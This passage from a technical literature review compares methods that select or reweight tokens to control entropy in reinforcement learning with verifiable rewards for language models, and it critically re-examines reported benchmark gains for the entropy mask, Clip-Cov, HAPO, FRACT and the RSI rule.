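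| Average | 52.6 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

The Gaussian method's average gain over GRPO is 2.7 points at 1.5B and 2.6 at 7B. Most of the gain comes from AMC, where the method solved four more problems than GRPO at 1.5B and three more at 7B. If every problem counted equally, regardless of benchmark, the gains would be about 2.2 and 1.3 points, with a standard error of up to 1.8. The method did worse than GRPO on AIME at 1.5B and on Minerva at 7B, although the paper claims improvements on all benchmarks.

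The later checkpoints are more convincing. On MATH500, the 1.5B model trained with GRPO scored 85.0% after 100 steps, 82.0% after 150 and 79.8% after 200. With the Gaussian kernel it scored 87.0%, 86.2% and 86.4%. At step 200 the Gaussian version led by 33 problems out of 500 on MATH500 and by 5.7 points on OlympiadBench. In these runs the kernel apparently did more to prevent a decline than to raise the best score.

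Other rows of the results table are not comparable in the same way. The 1.5B model before training is listed at 28.8% on AIME 2024, which is not a whole number of right answers out of 30, so the score must come from a different procedure. The table also lists DeepScaleR-1.5B, a released model trained on 40,000 problems, whose average of 57.0% is higher than the Gaussian method's.

### Restraining a small set of tokens

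Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, agree with Cui and colleagues that a small set of tokens causes entropy to collapse across the whole policy. Their method, SCOPE, therefore applies entropy control to very few tokens instead of reweighting the entire batch. Like Clip-Cov, it lets most tokens train normally, but it restrains the few harmful updates instead of deleting them.

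Lee also co-authored FRACT, which adds a KL penalty to GRPO at a sparse selection of tokens. FRACT selects them with a score based on a learned committor (in physics, the probability that a process reaches one outcome before another) and on how changes in that probability relate to changes in entropy. On Qwen2.5 base models, FRACT beat KL-Cov in accuracy averaged over 16 samples by 3.7 points at 1.5B, 3.4 at 3B and 4.5 at 7B. At 7B it raised both pass@1 and pass@64 on all four tests, with about 1.5% more computation.

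FRACT's controls test whether any penalty of the same total size would help, regardless of which tokens it falls on. At 1.5B, spreading the same amount of penalty over randomly selected tokens gained only 0.9 points, and a version called Anti-FRACT ended 0.7 points below GRPO. Evidently, a gentle penalty does not help by itself if the method picks the wrong tokens. KL-Cov already penalizes its selected tokens instead of excluding them, and FRACT improves on it by scoring tokens differently. The result is therefore stronger evidence for choosing tokens better than for weighting them instead of excluding them.

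### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument for weighting in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. They ask how much credit a token could deserve for the outcome of a response. Their ideal learning signal is the change in the probability that the model wrote a given token when all we learn about the response is whether its final answer was right. In the earlier example with three tokens, the model writes the first with a probability of 0.7, and only that token leads to a right answer. The probability that the model wrote the first token therefore rises from 0.7 to 1 if we learn that the answer was right, and falls to 0 if we learn that it was wrong.

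Averaged over all tokens and outcomes, the shift equals the conditional mutual information between the next token o_t and the reward r, given the preceding text s_t. This quantity can never exceed the token entropy:

$$I(o_t;\,r\mid s_t)\ \le\ H_t$$

In the example, the information is 0.61 and the entropy is 0.80. At a position split 99% to 1%, entropy caps the information at 0.056, so we can learn very little from the outcome about which token the model wrote there. On this view, low-entropy positions deserve only small updates on average, and entropy can serve as a rough guide because computing the exact shift takes too much computation.

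High entropy does not guarantee high mutual information with the reward. A position split evenly between "thus" and "so" has an entropy of 0.69, but if both words lead to right answers equally often, the mutual information is zero. He and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a ceiling and not an estimate of credit. Their rule does not use a second ceiling, which exists because the reward is either right or wrong and so can carry at most ln 2, or about 0.693, of information about any token. The mask's threshold in the Qwen3-8B texts was 0.672, which is already close to that ceiling, so the bound gives hardly any reason to train harder on the higher-entropy positions among those the mask keeps.

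He and colleagues object to a two-way split by entropy mainly because it ignores the direction of the update. An uncertain choice should be reinforced if the answer is right and discouraged if it is wrong. They therefore divided tokens into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the token's entropy was above the average for that prompt's responses, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time. They ran each version twice, for 120 steps, and averaged the results.

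Training on low-entropy tokens in right answers raised accuracy early but caused entropy to collapse. It took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens in right answers to reach the same avg@32 on AIME 2024, and its pass@32 was 12% lower. High-entropy tokens were also more useful in wrong answers, where training on them converged about 1.5 times as fast. But training on low-entropy tokens in wrong answers still improved test scores, and it preserved more entropy than training on either kind of token in right answers. A mask based only on entropy would discard these tokens along with the low-entropy tokens in right answers, whose reinforcement makes entropy collapse.

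Their method, Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), keeps every token and adjusts its advantage:

$$A^{h}_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{H_{i,t}-\mu_H}{\sigma_H},\ -\frac{|A_i|}{\varphi},\ \frac{|A_i|}{\varphi}\right)$$

where μ_H and σ_H are the mean and standard deviation of token entropy in the group of responses. An above-average entropy strengthens the update in whichever direction it already points, and a below-average entropy weakens it. With their settings of α = 0.2 and φ = 2, the adjustment can never exceed 10% of the original advantage. All weights therefore lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the most uncertain token in a response counts at most 1.22 times as much as the most confident one. HAPO is much closer to ordinary training than to the mask.

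He and colleagues compared HAPO with other methods on six mathematics tests. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-8k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.8 | 53.9 |
| DAPO | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| Entropy mask | 47.9 | 53.7 |
| KL-Cov | 46.4 | 56.5 |
| HAPO | 48.6 | 57.0 |

HAPO leads GRPO by 4.8 points at 7B, but this figure overstates the effect of the weights. He et al. list GRPO among the baselines they tested using released models rather than training their own, though they also describe reproducing a GRPO run. They trained the entropy baselines with the same software and DAPO's stabilizing changes, so they compared HAPO with the mask under nearly the same conditions. HAPO's lead over the mask is 0.7 points at 7B, where the mask did better on three of the six tests, and 3.3 points at 1.5B. Its lead over DAPO is 1.4 points at 7B and 1.9 points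 at 1.5B.

The KL-Cov row needs more caution because He and colleagues describe the method as a "coverage-aware" penalty on distance from a reference model and do not mention covariance. Cui and colleagues instead penalize distance from the policy that sampled the responses, and only at tokens with high covariance scores. The error may be only in the description, since He and colleagues also say they used the original code where they had to reproduce a baseline.

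They then switched off the adjustment for one group of tokens at a time, averaging over three trials. The 7B average fell from 48.6% to 47.2% for high-entropy tokens in wrong answers, 47.4% for high-entropy tokens in right answers, 47.7% for low-entropy tokens in wrong answers and 48.1% for low-entropy tokens in right answers. Switching off the adjustment for low-entropy tokens restores their full weight, so the smaller losses there suggest that weakening their updates helped a little. The four losses add up to 4.0 points, nearly three times HAPO's lead over DAPO. Either the adjustments depend strongly on one another or part of these differences is noise between runs.

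Weights can also be based on measures other than next-token entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reweights tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. The paper does this to test its analysis rather than to propose a finished method.

### The reply open to the excluders

Masking tokens is simpler than weighting them. In the training library Swift, a single parameter controls the mask, and 0.2 is the value for the original experiments. Archer requires a cut-off, two clipping limits and two penalty weights, and its KL penalty needs the frozen reference model that DAPO had dropped. HAPO has two settings. The Gaussian kernel needs no tuning, but each token's weight then depends on the spread of scores in the batch.

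Those who favor excluding tokens can also cite Wang and colleagues, who concluded from their results with the mask that low-entropy tokens may have little effect on reasoning or may even hinder it. If so, carefully adjusting the updates of these tokens would gain little. HAPO's ablation partly supports this view, since giving low-entropy tokens full weight worked slightly worse than giving them reduced weight.

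Wang and colleagues' mask experiments gave each token either full weight or none. They cannot rule out that a token that does harm at full weight may still help at a fifth of that weight, or under a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting probability. The experiments on weighting don't settle the matter for large models either, because those on Archer, the Gaussian kernel, FRACT and HAPO all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found clear gains from the mask only at 14B and 32B, so the weighting methods have so far been compared with it only at sizes where it offers little.

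## Does high entropy mark the tokens that matter?

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of their mask to high-entropy tokens acting as forks in the reasoning. Part of that success may instead have a mechanical explanation. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, training on that token usually changes very little, so leaving it out makes little difference.

### How entropy limits the size of an update

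*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the length of the logit gradient from the covariance argument, whose entries are 1 − p_k for the drawn token k and −p_j for every other token j. Averaging the squared length over all the tokens the model might draw gives a simple result:

$$\|g_k\|^2 = 1-2p_k+\sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{k\sim p}\,\|g_k\|^2 = 1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

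The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. The expected squared size of the gradient is 0.02 for a 99% to 1% split, 0.18 for a 90% to 10% split, and 0.5 for an even split. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 1 − e^(−H) on this expected squared size, where H is the entropy. Half of the positions in the Qwen3-8B responses had an entropy below 0.01, so their expected squared gradients were also below 0.01, less than a fiftieth of the value for an even split. At these positions the mask mostly removes gradients that were already close to zero.

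But the mask removes 80% of the tokens, not 50%. A 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.33, well below the threshold of 0.672, yet its expected squared gradient is more than a third of that of an even split. The squared gradient also depends heavily on which token the model draws. With a 99% to 1% split, it is 0.0002 if the model draws the likely token and 1.96 if it draws the unlikely one, and the mask discards the token in either case.

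Small gradients can explain why the mask does no harm, but not why accuracy improved by 4 points at 32B. Removing gradients near zero should leave accuracy about the same. For the mask to help, the discarded tokens must have been hurting training, either because many small gradients added up or because a few large ones disrupted it. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) makes a case for the second possibility, since unlikely tokens have the largest gradients and can dominate the update. However, the mask removes unlikely tokens only where the model is confident.

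### Where training changes the model's choices

In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied which tokens change during RLVR. They divided a GRPO run into a rising stage, in which accuracy climbs and entropy falls, and a plateau, in which both level off. During the plateau, updates changed the probability of more than 99% of tokens by less than 0.06. The larger changes were mainly to high-entropy tokens, whose probability rose in right answers and fell in wrong ones. They conclude that progress during the plateau comes from resolving uncertainty at forks.

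This agrees with Wang and colleagues, but here too, much of the pattern follows from the size of the gradients. With two options, the same small change in the logits changes a token's probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%, whether or not the choice matters.

The kinds of token that changed most also fit the idea of forks only loosely. Among the 20% of tokens with the largest changes, numerals and mathematical symbols had the highest proportion on Deng and colleagues' measure (0.039), followed by words for checking or planning (0.034), general vocabulary (0.033), and connectives such as "therefore" and "however" (0.031). The differences are small, but connectives ranked last even though Wang and colleagues put them forward as typical forks.

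In the rising stage, entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, including stray words in mathematical answers. Garbled text, mixed languages and badly formatted answers became rarer at the same time. Some high-entropy positions early in training evidently occur where the model might lapse into nonsense. Training on them helps by cleaning up the output rather than by settling a choice between lines of reasoning.

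Deng and colleagues also tested the influence of individual tokens. They replaced a token with the most likely alternative, generated several continuations from each version and compared how often the two versions led to a correct answer. Entropy was high at both the beginning and the end of responses. Replacing high-entropy tokens in the first fifth of a response changed accuracy considerably, while replacing those in the last fifth barely changed it. So tokens with similarly high entropy can have very different effects on the answer.

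Yet giving later tokens a stronger update raised accuracy above both ordinary GRPO and a version that favoured early tokens. It also produced longer answers (1,146 tokens on average, against 904 when early tokens were favoured), which may account for some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that the tokens that influence the answer are not necessarily the best ones to emphasize in training.

### Uncertainty about wording

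Entropy can be high at a token just because the model could phrase the same step in several ways. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no agreement among studies on whether high entropy marks forks in the reasoning or just uncertainty.

Attempts to count the genuine forks suggest that they are a minority of high-entropy tokens. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function in the solution. More than half of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others varied only the phrasing or the details of a calculation. A mask that selected these high-entropy tokens would therefore keep most planning tokens, along with at least nine other tokens for each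 one.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly formatting symbols and common terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" appeared among the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability. This need not contradict the word lists of Wang and colleagues, who averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences. A word can have a high average entropy even if it rarely appears in the top 1%.

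*ARES* (2025), which studies models that reason about both images and text, averages entropy over a short window of consecutive tokens to filter out brief uncertainty about punctuation or function words. This average detected tokens critical to the reasoning better than single-token entropy did, although windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. They list 71 connectives, add formatting tokens and call the whole set the scaffold. If s is the probability that the next token belongs to it, entropy splits into three parts:

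$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

H_b(s) is the uncertainty over whether a scaffold token comes next, H^S is the uncertainty over which one, and H^C is the uncertainty over which of the remaining tokens comes next if the model skips the scaffold. Suppose the model writes "thus" or "so" with a probability of 25% each and otherwise goes straight to 12. The entropy is 1.04, but H^C is zero. In the middle of a calculation, an even choice between 12 and 7 has an entropy of only 0.69. The mask would rank the first position higher, although only the choice at the second affects the result.

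The scaffold made up 26% to 41% of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in models pretrained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model. It made up 19% to 24% in general, code and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, which the researchers measured on reference solutions.

The choice of connective can still affect what follows, however. In one distilled model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between the connective and the first content token after it. Part of that could be grammar, since different connectives require different next words. They also ran two preregistered training experiments, which had null results, so nobody has yet shown that separating the scaffold from the content improves RLVR.

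### Finding forks by running the alternatives

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, test candidates for forks by checking whether a different token leads to a different answer. They object that entropy can be high when the options are nearly synonymous, as with "company" and "company's". Their method works as follows:

1. Generate a response, always taking the most probable token.
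2. Select the five positions with the highest entropy.
3. At each position, substitute each of the three likeliest alternatives.
4. Generate ten continuations from each substitution at a temperature of 0.7.
5. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different final answer from the original.

This takes 150 continuations per response, which is affordable for analysis but expensive at every training step.

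They applied it to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to decide whether two figures in company documents refer to the same fact. In the model trained on worked examples and then with RLVR, common forks included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". In the model trained with RLVR alone, they were more often general words such as "but", "if" and "because". The test therefore excludes synonyms but not connectives, since replacing a connective changed the answer at some positions.

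The method can only partly check the entropy mask. It examines only high-entropy positions, so it can identify false forks but not forks that entropy misses. It also doesn't compare the substitutions with fresh continuations from the original token, as Deng and colleagues did. If the answer to a question changed half the time whatever the model wrote, a position with no influence would still pass the test about 76% of the time. Some forks, such as "different", may also just state the verdict that the reasoning has already reached.

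### The token that was drawn

Entropy is the same whichever token the model draws, yet the update depends heavily on the draw. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine the two in the Relative Surprisal Index (RSI):

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t = 1+\frac{\log p(o_t)}{H_t}$$

Entropy is the average of −log p, so the index compares how surprising the drawn token was with the average surprise at that position. It is positive when the token is less surprising than average and negative when it is more surprising. Its maximum is 1, and its average over the tokens the model might draw is zero. RSI has the same sign as S_k, which Wang, Xie and colleagues use to predict whether rewarding a token lowers or raises entropy.

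Lv and colleagues train only on tokens whose RSI is between −6 and an upper limit set for each model size. The upper limit is 0.95 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 7B model. The table compares this rule with an entropy mask whose threshold is 0.672.

| Probabilities at the position | Drawn token | Entropy | RSI | Entropy mask | RSI rule at 3B | RSI rule at 7B |
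|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.82 | drops | keeps | drops |
| 99%, 1% | 1% | 0.056 | −81 | drops | drops | drops |
| 60%, 40% | 40% | 0.673 | −0.36 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 60%, 39.9%, 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.680 | −9.2 | keeps | drops | drops |

The RSI rule removes very unlikely tokens even at uncertain positions. For the smaller models, it also keeps many confident tokens that the entropy mask would remove. With two options and an upper limit of 0.9, the rule drops a confident token only when its probability reaches about 99.99%.

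Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO, the entropy mask and the RSI rule. The scores below are percentages, averaged over AIME 2024 to 2026 and AMC 2022 to 2024, with 32 samples per problem.

| Model | GRPO | Entropy mask | RSI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.2 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| 3B | 18.5 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 29.9 | 31.2 |

The entropy mask did slightly worse than GRPO on the two smaller models and slightly better on the largest, which fits the earlier pattern of larger gains in larger models. The RSI rule scored highest at every size and produced shorter answers than GRPO, so longer reasoning cannot explain its gains. Those gains come mostly from AMC, where they range from 3.8 to 6.0 points, while on AIME they are all below 0.7 points.

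The size of the advantage depends on the upper limit. Lv and colleagues tried three limits at each model size, and their main results use the best one for each. With a single limit of 0.9, the gain over GRPO is 0.5 points at 1.5B, 3.3 at 3B and 0.1 at 7B, and the 7B model falls behind the entropy mask. All nine combinations beat GRPO, but each run used only one random seed. The RSI rule divides the loss by the number of tokens it keeps in a response, while the mask of Wang and colleagues divides by all tokens. RSI therefore gives each kept token more weight, which could explain some of the difference.

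An ablation supports using both limits. For the 3B model, accuracy fell from 21.8% to 19.1% without the upper limit and to 18.5% without the lower one, which is no better than GRPO. Keeping only tokens with a probability between 10% and 90%, regardless of entropy, gave 16.2%. Like the entropy mask, this filter discards confident tokens, but it also discards every token below 10%, including reasonable choices at positions with many options.

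### Confident mistakes

If the model is confident but wrong, its entropy is low and the mask removes the token. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the answers and a stronger teacher model supplies target probabilities at every position. For between 3% and 15% of tokens, the student's entropy was low but its probabilities differed strongly from the teacher's. Examples include an arithmetic error and a variable that the student failed to replace with its value. A score based on entropy alone cannot separate these tokens from those where the student is confident and right.

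They then trained students on only 10% of the tokens, chosen either by entropy or by this mixture of confidence and disagreement. These are the scores on MATH500, in percent:

| Student | All tokens | 10% by entropy | 10% by confident disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.1 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

Confidently wrong tokens contain useful information, since training on them alone nearly matches training on all tokens. They are not always more useful than uncertain ones, because selecting tokens by entropy worked better for two of the three students. On a planning benchmark, where one bad commitment can ruin a plan, training on just 20% of tokens, selected for confident disagreement, beat full training by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

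The finding does not transfer directly to RLVR, which has no teacher to supply a correction. Suppose the student gives 99% to a wrong token and the teacher reverses the odds. The distillation loss then has a gradient of magnitude 0.09 on each of the two logits. In RLVR, if the model samples the wrong token and the answer fails, an advantage of −1 produces a gradient of magnitude only 0.01 on each. Even without the mask, RLVR therefore hardly corrects confident mistakes, so masking them loses little. The main loss is the large gradient from the occasional sample in which the model picks the right 1% token and succeeds.

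Evidence from RLVR itself is thinner. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, the same group, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), argue that training can reinforce wrong lines of reasoning, which then crowd out valid alternatives. They measure this by how much more likely a whole wrong response has become since training began, so the result does not show which tokens are at fault. He and colleagues inspected two sample responses and found some overconfident errors at low-entropy tokens, but they still considered low entropy to be generally associated with routine steps. Their training runs on low-entropy tokens from wrong answers are better evidence on this point.

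*Beyond the Fork*, a 2025 blog post by Fuyang Cui (not the Cui behind Clip-Cov), compared a 3-billion-parameter student with a larger teacher over more than 300,000 tokens. Confident disagreements were more common in wrong answers, but the worst cases included LaTeX brackets and words such as "To" and "First", where the difference may only be one of style. Mistakes can also occur at high entropy. In an example from *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a model wrote "e" instead of a number in "x-2=e" at a high-entropy position, so the mask would keep that token.

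### Testing the tokens each mask keeps

Continuation experiments could show directly whether entropy selects the tokens that matter. Researchers would sample positions from responses in a training batch, taking equal numbers from those the entropy mask keeps, those the RSI rule keeps and those both drop. At each position, they would generate continuations from the original token and from its alternatives, then compare success rates. Unlike the method of Pang and colleagues, this experiment would include low-entropy positions.

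The results would need weighting by how often the model makes each choice. Replacing a digit that the model was 99% sure of may ruin the answer every time, but the model rarely makes that replacement itself. With two options of probability p and 1 − p, whose success rates differ by d, the choice contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance in success. A 99% to 1% choice that fully determines success contributes 0.0099, about the same as the 0.01 from an even split where one option succeeds 20 percentage points more often. Low-entropy positions can therefore matter as much as forks, but only if their rare alternatives are decisive.

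The experiment needs to separate synonyms from alternatives that change the meaning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of whole sentences by resampling them, and found that the new sentence often resembles the old one. Its preferred measure therefore counts only resamples with a different meaning. Judging a single token would also require many continuations. With ten continuations from each option, the standard error of the difference in success rate can reach 22 percentage points, so the experiment could compare large groups of tokens but not judge individual ones.

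Researchers would then have to train on equal numbers of tokens from each group, because Deng and colleagues got better results by emphasizing late tokens that had little effect on the answer.

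## Does it matter which tokens are chosen?

The entropy mask and Clip-Cov both assume that certain tokens need special treatment. A simple test is to select the same number of tokens at random. If random selection works equally well, the benefit must come from a cruder effect, such as training on fewer tokens or reinforcing successful answers less strongly.

### A random counterpart to Clip-Cov

Jin and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with GRPO on the DAPO mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts and made four updates on them. Their control, Rand-Pos-Clip, removes the same proportion of tokens as Clip-Cov but chooses them at random from those with positive advantages. They evaluated each model on five mathematics tests, on LiveCodeBench for coding and on IF-Eval for instruction following, with 64 answers per question.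 The table compares the control with the three runs described earlier, showing the average score on the mathematics tests, in percent, and the entropy at the end of training.

| Method | avg@64 | pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.99 | 71.26 | 0.018 |
| Clip-Cov | 44.96 | 75.83 | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.54 | 74.43 | 0.197 |
| Rand-Pos-Clip | 44.88 | 73.13 | 0.058 |

The mean accuracies of GRPO, Clip-Cov and random removal are within 0.11 points of each other. Choosing tokens by Clip-Cov's rule therefore had no advantage over choosing them at random, but neither method improved on GRPO, so there was no gain that the choice of tokens could explain.

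Clip-Cov looks better on pass@64, where it gained 4.6 points over GRPO and random removal gained 1.9. However, these gains are averaged across benchmarks, so a 30-problem AIME exam has the same weight as MATH500 with its 500 problems. Out of all 872 problems, GRPO solved 677 at least once, random removal 708 (31 more) and Clip-Cov 725 (48 more). By this count, random removal achieved about two thirds of Clip-Cov's gain. Random removal also matches KL-Cov on pass@64 (79.8% and 79.7%) if we leave out AIME 2025, which Jin and colleagues used to choose the best checkpoint of each run.

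Jin and colleagues ran each method only once, and other results in their study suggest how much runs can differ. They trained nine models with plain GRPO and one update per round, on sets of 1,246 to about 17,000 problems. These models ended with similar entropy, between 0.086 and 0.118, but their pass@64 ranged from 72.0% to 75.3%. Clip-Cov's 2.7-point lead over random removal is smaller than this 3.3-point range, but its much higher entropy is harder to attribute to chance.

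### How little the random control changes

Clip-Cov's original setting removes 0.02% of tokens. If Jin and colleagues kept that setting and half of the tokens had positive advantages, their control removed about one in 2,500 positive-advantage tokens. With the later default of 0.1%, it would have removed one in 500. Both shares are too small to noticeably change the balance between rewards and penalties.

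Random removal should also have little effect on entropy, because a random sample of rewarded tokens contains both likely and unlikely ones. In the formula of Wang, Xie and colleagues, the effects of rewarding these two kinds average to zero over the tokens the model might draw at a position. Yet the run with random removal ended with three times GRPO's entropy. This may be ordinary variation between two nearly identical runs, in which case the control is closer to a second GRPO baseline than to a rival method.

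Besides choosing tokens at random, the control differs from Clip-Cov in which answers it removes them from. By the score arithmetic above, Clip-Cov mostly removes unlikely tokens from wrong answers, whereas the control removes tokens only from right ones. Jin and colleagues limited the control to tokens with positive advantages because they expected unlikely tokens with low advantages to be too rare to matter. But rare tokens can still account for much of the fall in entropy, as in the earlier three-token example.

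A closer control would exclude the same number of tokens from the update, but choose them at random from wrong answers. If this preserved as much entropy as Clip-Cov, blocking penalties would be enough, without using the score to choose tokens. One could also increase the number of randomly excluded tokens until entropy reached 0.2, then compare pass@64 with Clip-Cov's at the same entropy.

### Changing the balance of rewards and penalties

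Other runs in the study changed the balance much more, including the two described earlier that used only non-negative or only non-positive advantages. Jin and colleagues also developed Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which keeps all tokens but adjusts the loss weight of those with positive advantages during training. It applies the same adjustment to all of them, without trying to identify the important ones. The original version of the paper tested two variants, listed here as A and B.

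| Tokens or weighting | avg@64 | pass@64 | Final entropy | LiveCodeBench avg@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (GRPO) | 44.99 | 71.26 | 0.018 | 12.37 |
| Only non-negative advantages | 42.30 | 67.65 | 0.015 | 10.92 |
| Only non-positive advantages | 42.70 | 73.49 | 0.884 | 3.64 |
| Reweighting A | 44.85 | 72.03 | 0.330 | 4.92 |
| Reweighting B | 45.05 | 72.14 | 0.052 | 6.93 |
| Clip-Cov | 44.96 | 75.83 | 0.209 | 7.85 |

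Both one-sided runs lost more than two points of mean math accuracy, so the model evidently benefits from both rewards and penalties. Reweighting avoided this loss, and Variant A ended with almost the same accuracy as GRPO and 18 times its entropy.

Reweighting did not match Clip-Cov's pass@64, though. Variant A kept more entropy than Clip-Cov but scored 3.8 points lower. An adaptive entropy bonus with a floor of 0.2 is a closer comparison because it ended with almost exactly the same entropy as KL-Cov. Its pass@64 was 72.1%, compared with 74.4% for KL-Cov and 75.8% for Clip-Cov, and its avg@64 of 43.1% was also the lowest of the three. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of tokens matters beyond its effect on entropy, but it comes from single runs.

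Reducing the number of updates per round from four to one brought plain GRPO close to Clip-Cov without selecting any tokens. It reached a pass@64 of 74.4% and an avg@64 of 44.1%. Anyone starting from four updates could try this simpler change first.

Higher entropy lowered the coding scores. All these models trained only on mathematics, and GRPO scored 12.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 7.9% for Clip-Cov and 8.8% for random removal. Their pass@64 was almost the same, at 34.2% to 34.6%, so the models with higher entropy could solve about as many problems but did so less consistently. One possible reason is that Jin and colleagues sampled the answers at temperature 1, where a less certain model makes more random errors, and a single wrong token can break a program.

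### The check on Llama

The revised paper repeats some of these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not those with Clip-Cov or random removal. It includes a version of Positive-Advantage Reweighting that uses the current entropy to set the weights.

| Training of the Llama model | avg@64 | pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.63 | 54.42 | not given |
| GRPO, one update per round | 26.03 | 53.67 | 0.136 |
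| GRPO, four updates per round | 21.35 | 57.39 | 0.038 |
| Four updates, only non-negative advantages | 20.98 | 58.76 | 0.028 |
| Four updates, only non-positive advantages | 17.10 | 56.98 | 2.180 |
| Four updates, entropy-guided reweighting | 21.63 | 57.07 | 0.195 |

Reweighting held this model's entropy at about 0.2, as intended, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and pass@64 fell by 0.3. Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe reweighting as improving overall performance. Reducing the number of updates from four to one raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points.

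Training only on non-negative advantages gave the lowest entropy on both models. On Qwen it also gave the lowest pass@64 of any run with four updates, but on Llama it gave the highest pass@64 in the table. The Llama result came from the two AIME exams, where the model solved five more problems than the one trained by GRPO with four updates. It solved fewer problems than the GRPO model on each of the other three tests.

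### Does entropy explain the differences between methods?

If selecting tokens helps only by preserving entropy, any other way of preserving it should help as much. Jin and colleagues found no general relationship between entropy and performance. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation between entropy and avg@64 was between −0.29 and 0.12 on the mathematics tests, −0.80 on LiveCodeBench and +0.67 on IF-Eval. But for the Llama model, the rank correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83.

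The Llama correlations come from six trained models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the 14 in the table does, the one for pass@64 on LiveCodeBench. The change of sign on IF-Eval may therefore be due to chance.

The Qwen results show a clearer pattern when we average the five mathematics tests and compare methods. Across the 15 runs with four updates per round in the original paper, final entropy has a rank correlation of 0.80 with pass@64 and −0.02 with avg@64. On this model, methods that kept more entropy usually solved more problems in 64 tries, whichever tokens they acted on, but did not score higher on average. The same calculation for the six Llama models gives a correlation of −0.77 with pass@64. This is not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that the Qwen pattern holds elsewhere.

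### What ordinary clipping does to entropy

PPO's clipping also removes tokens from the update, selecting them by how far their probabilities have moved. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2025, derives the effect on entropy. Let X be the tokens at a position whose probabilities have fallen below the lower limit since sampling, and Y those whose probabilities have risen above the upper limit. In the version for the natural policy gradient, entropy changes by

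$$\Delta H \propto -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}(\log p_a,A_a)+\sum_{a\in X}p_a A_a^-u_a-\sum_{a\in Y}p_a A_a^+u_a, \qquad u_a=-\log p_a-H$$

Here u_a measures how much more surprising token a is than the average token at that position. A_a^- is the average penalty for the token, counting rewards as zero, and A_a^+ is the average reward, counting penalties as zero.

The first term is the covariance from Cui and colleagues' second theorem. The other two terms account for the updates that clipping blocks. If the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

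Clipped tokens tend to be unlikely ones because language models often give a single token nearly all the probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, and an update lowers it to 98.7%. The combined probability of the others rises from 1% to 1.3%. If they rise in proportion, each grows by 30%, which is beyond the usual limit of 20%. For the rest of the round, rewards for these unlikely tokens have no effect. The 99% token can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%.

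The proof assumes a tabular policy, one previous update from a single sampled token, and a dominant token at each position. To check the last assumption, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. One token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

They then isolated the effect of clipping by giving responses random rewards. Random rewards don't depend on the tokens, so the covariance term averages to zero. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. In a newly initialized model, whose distributions were close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant. This fits the theory, because such a model has no dominant tokens.

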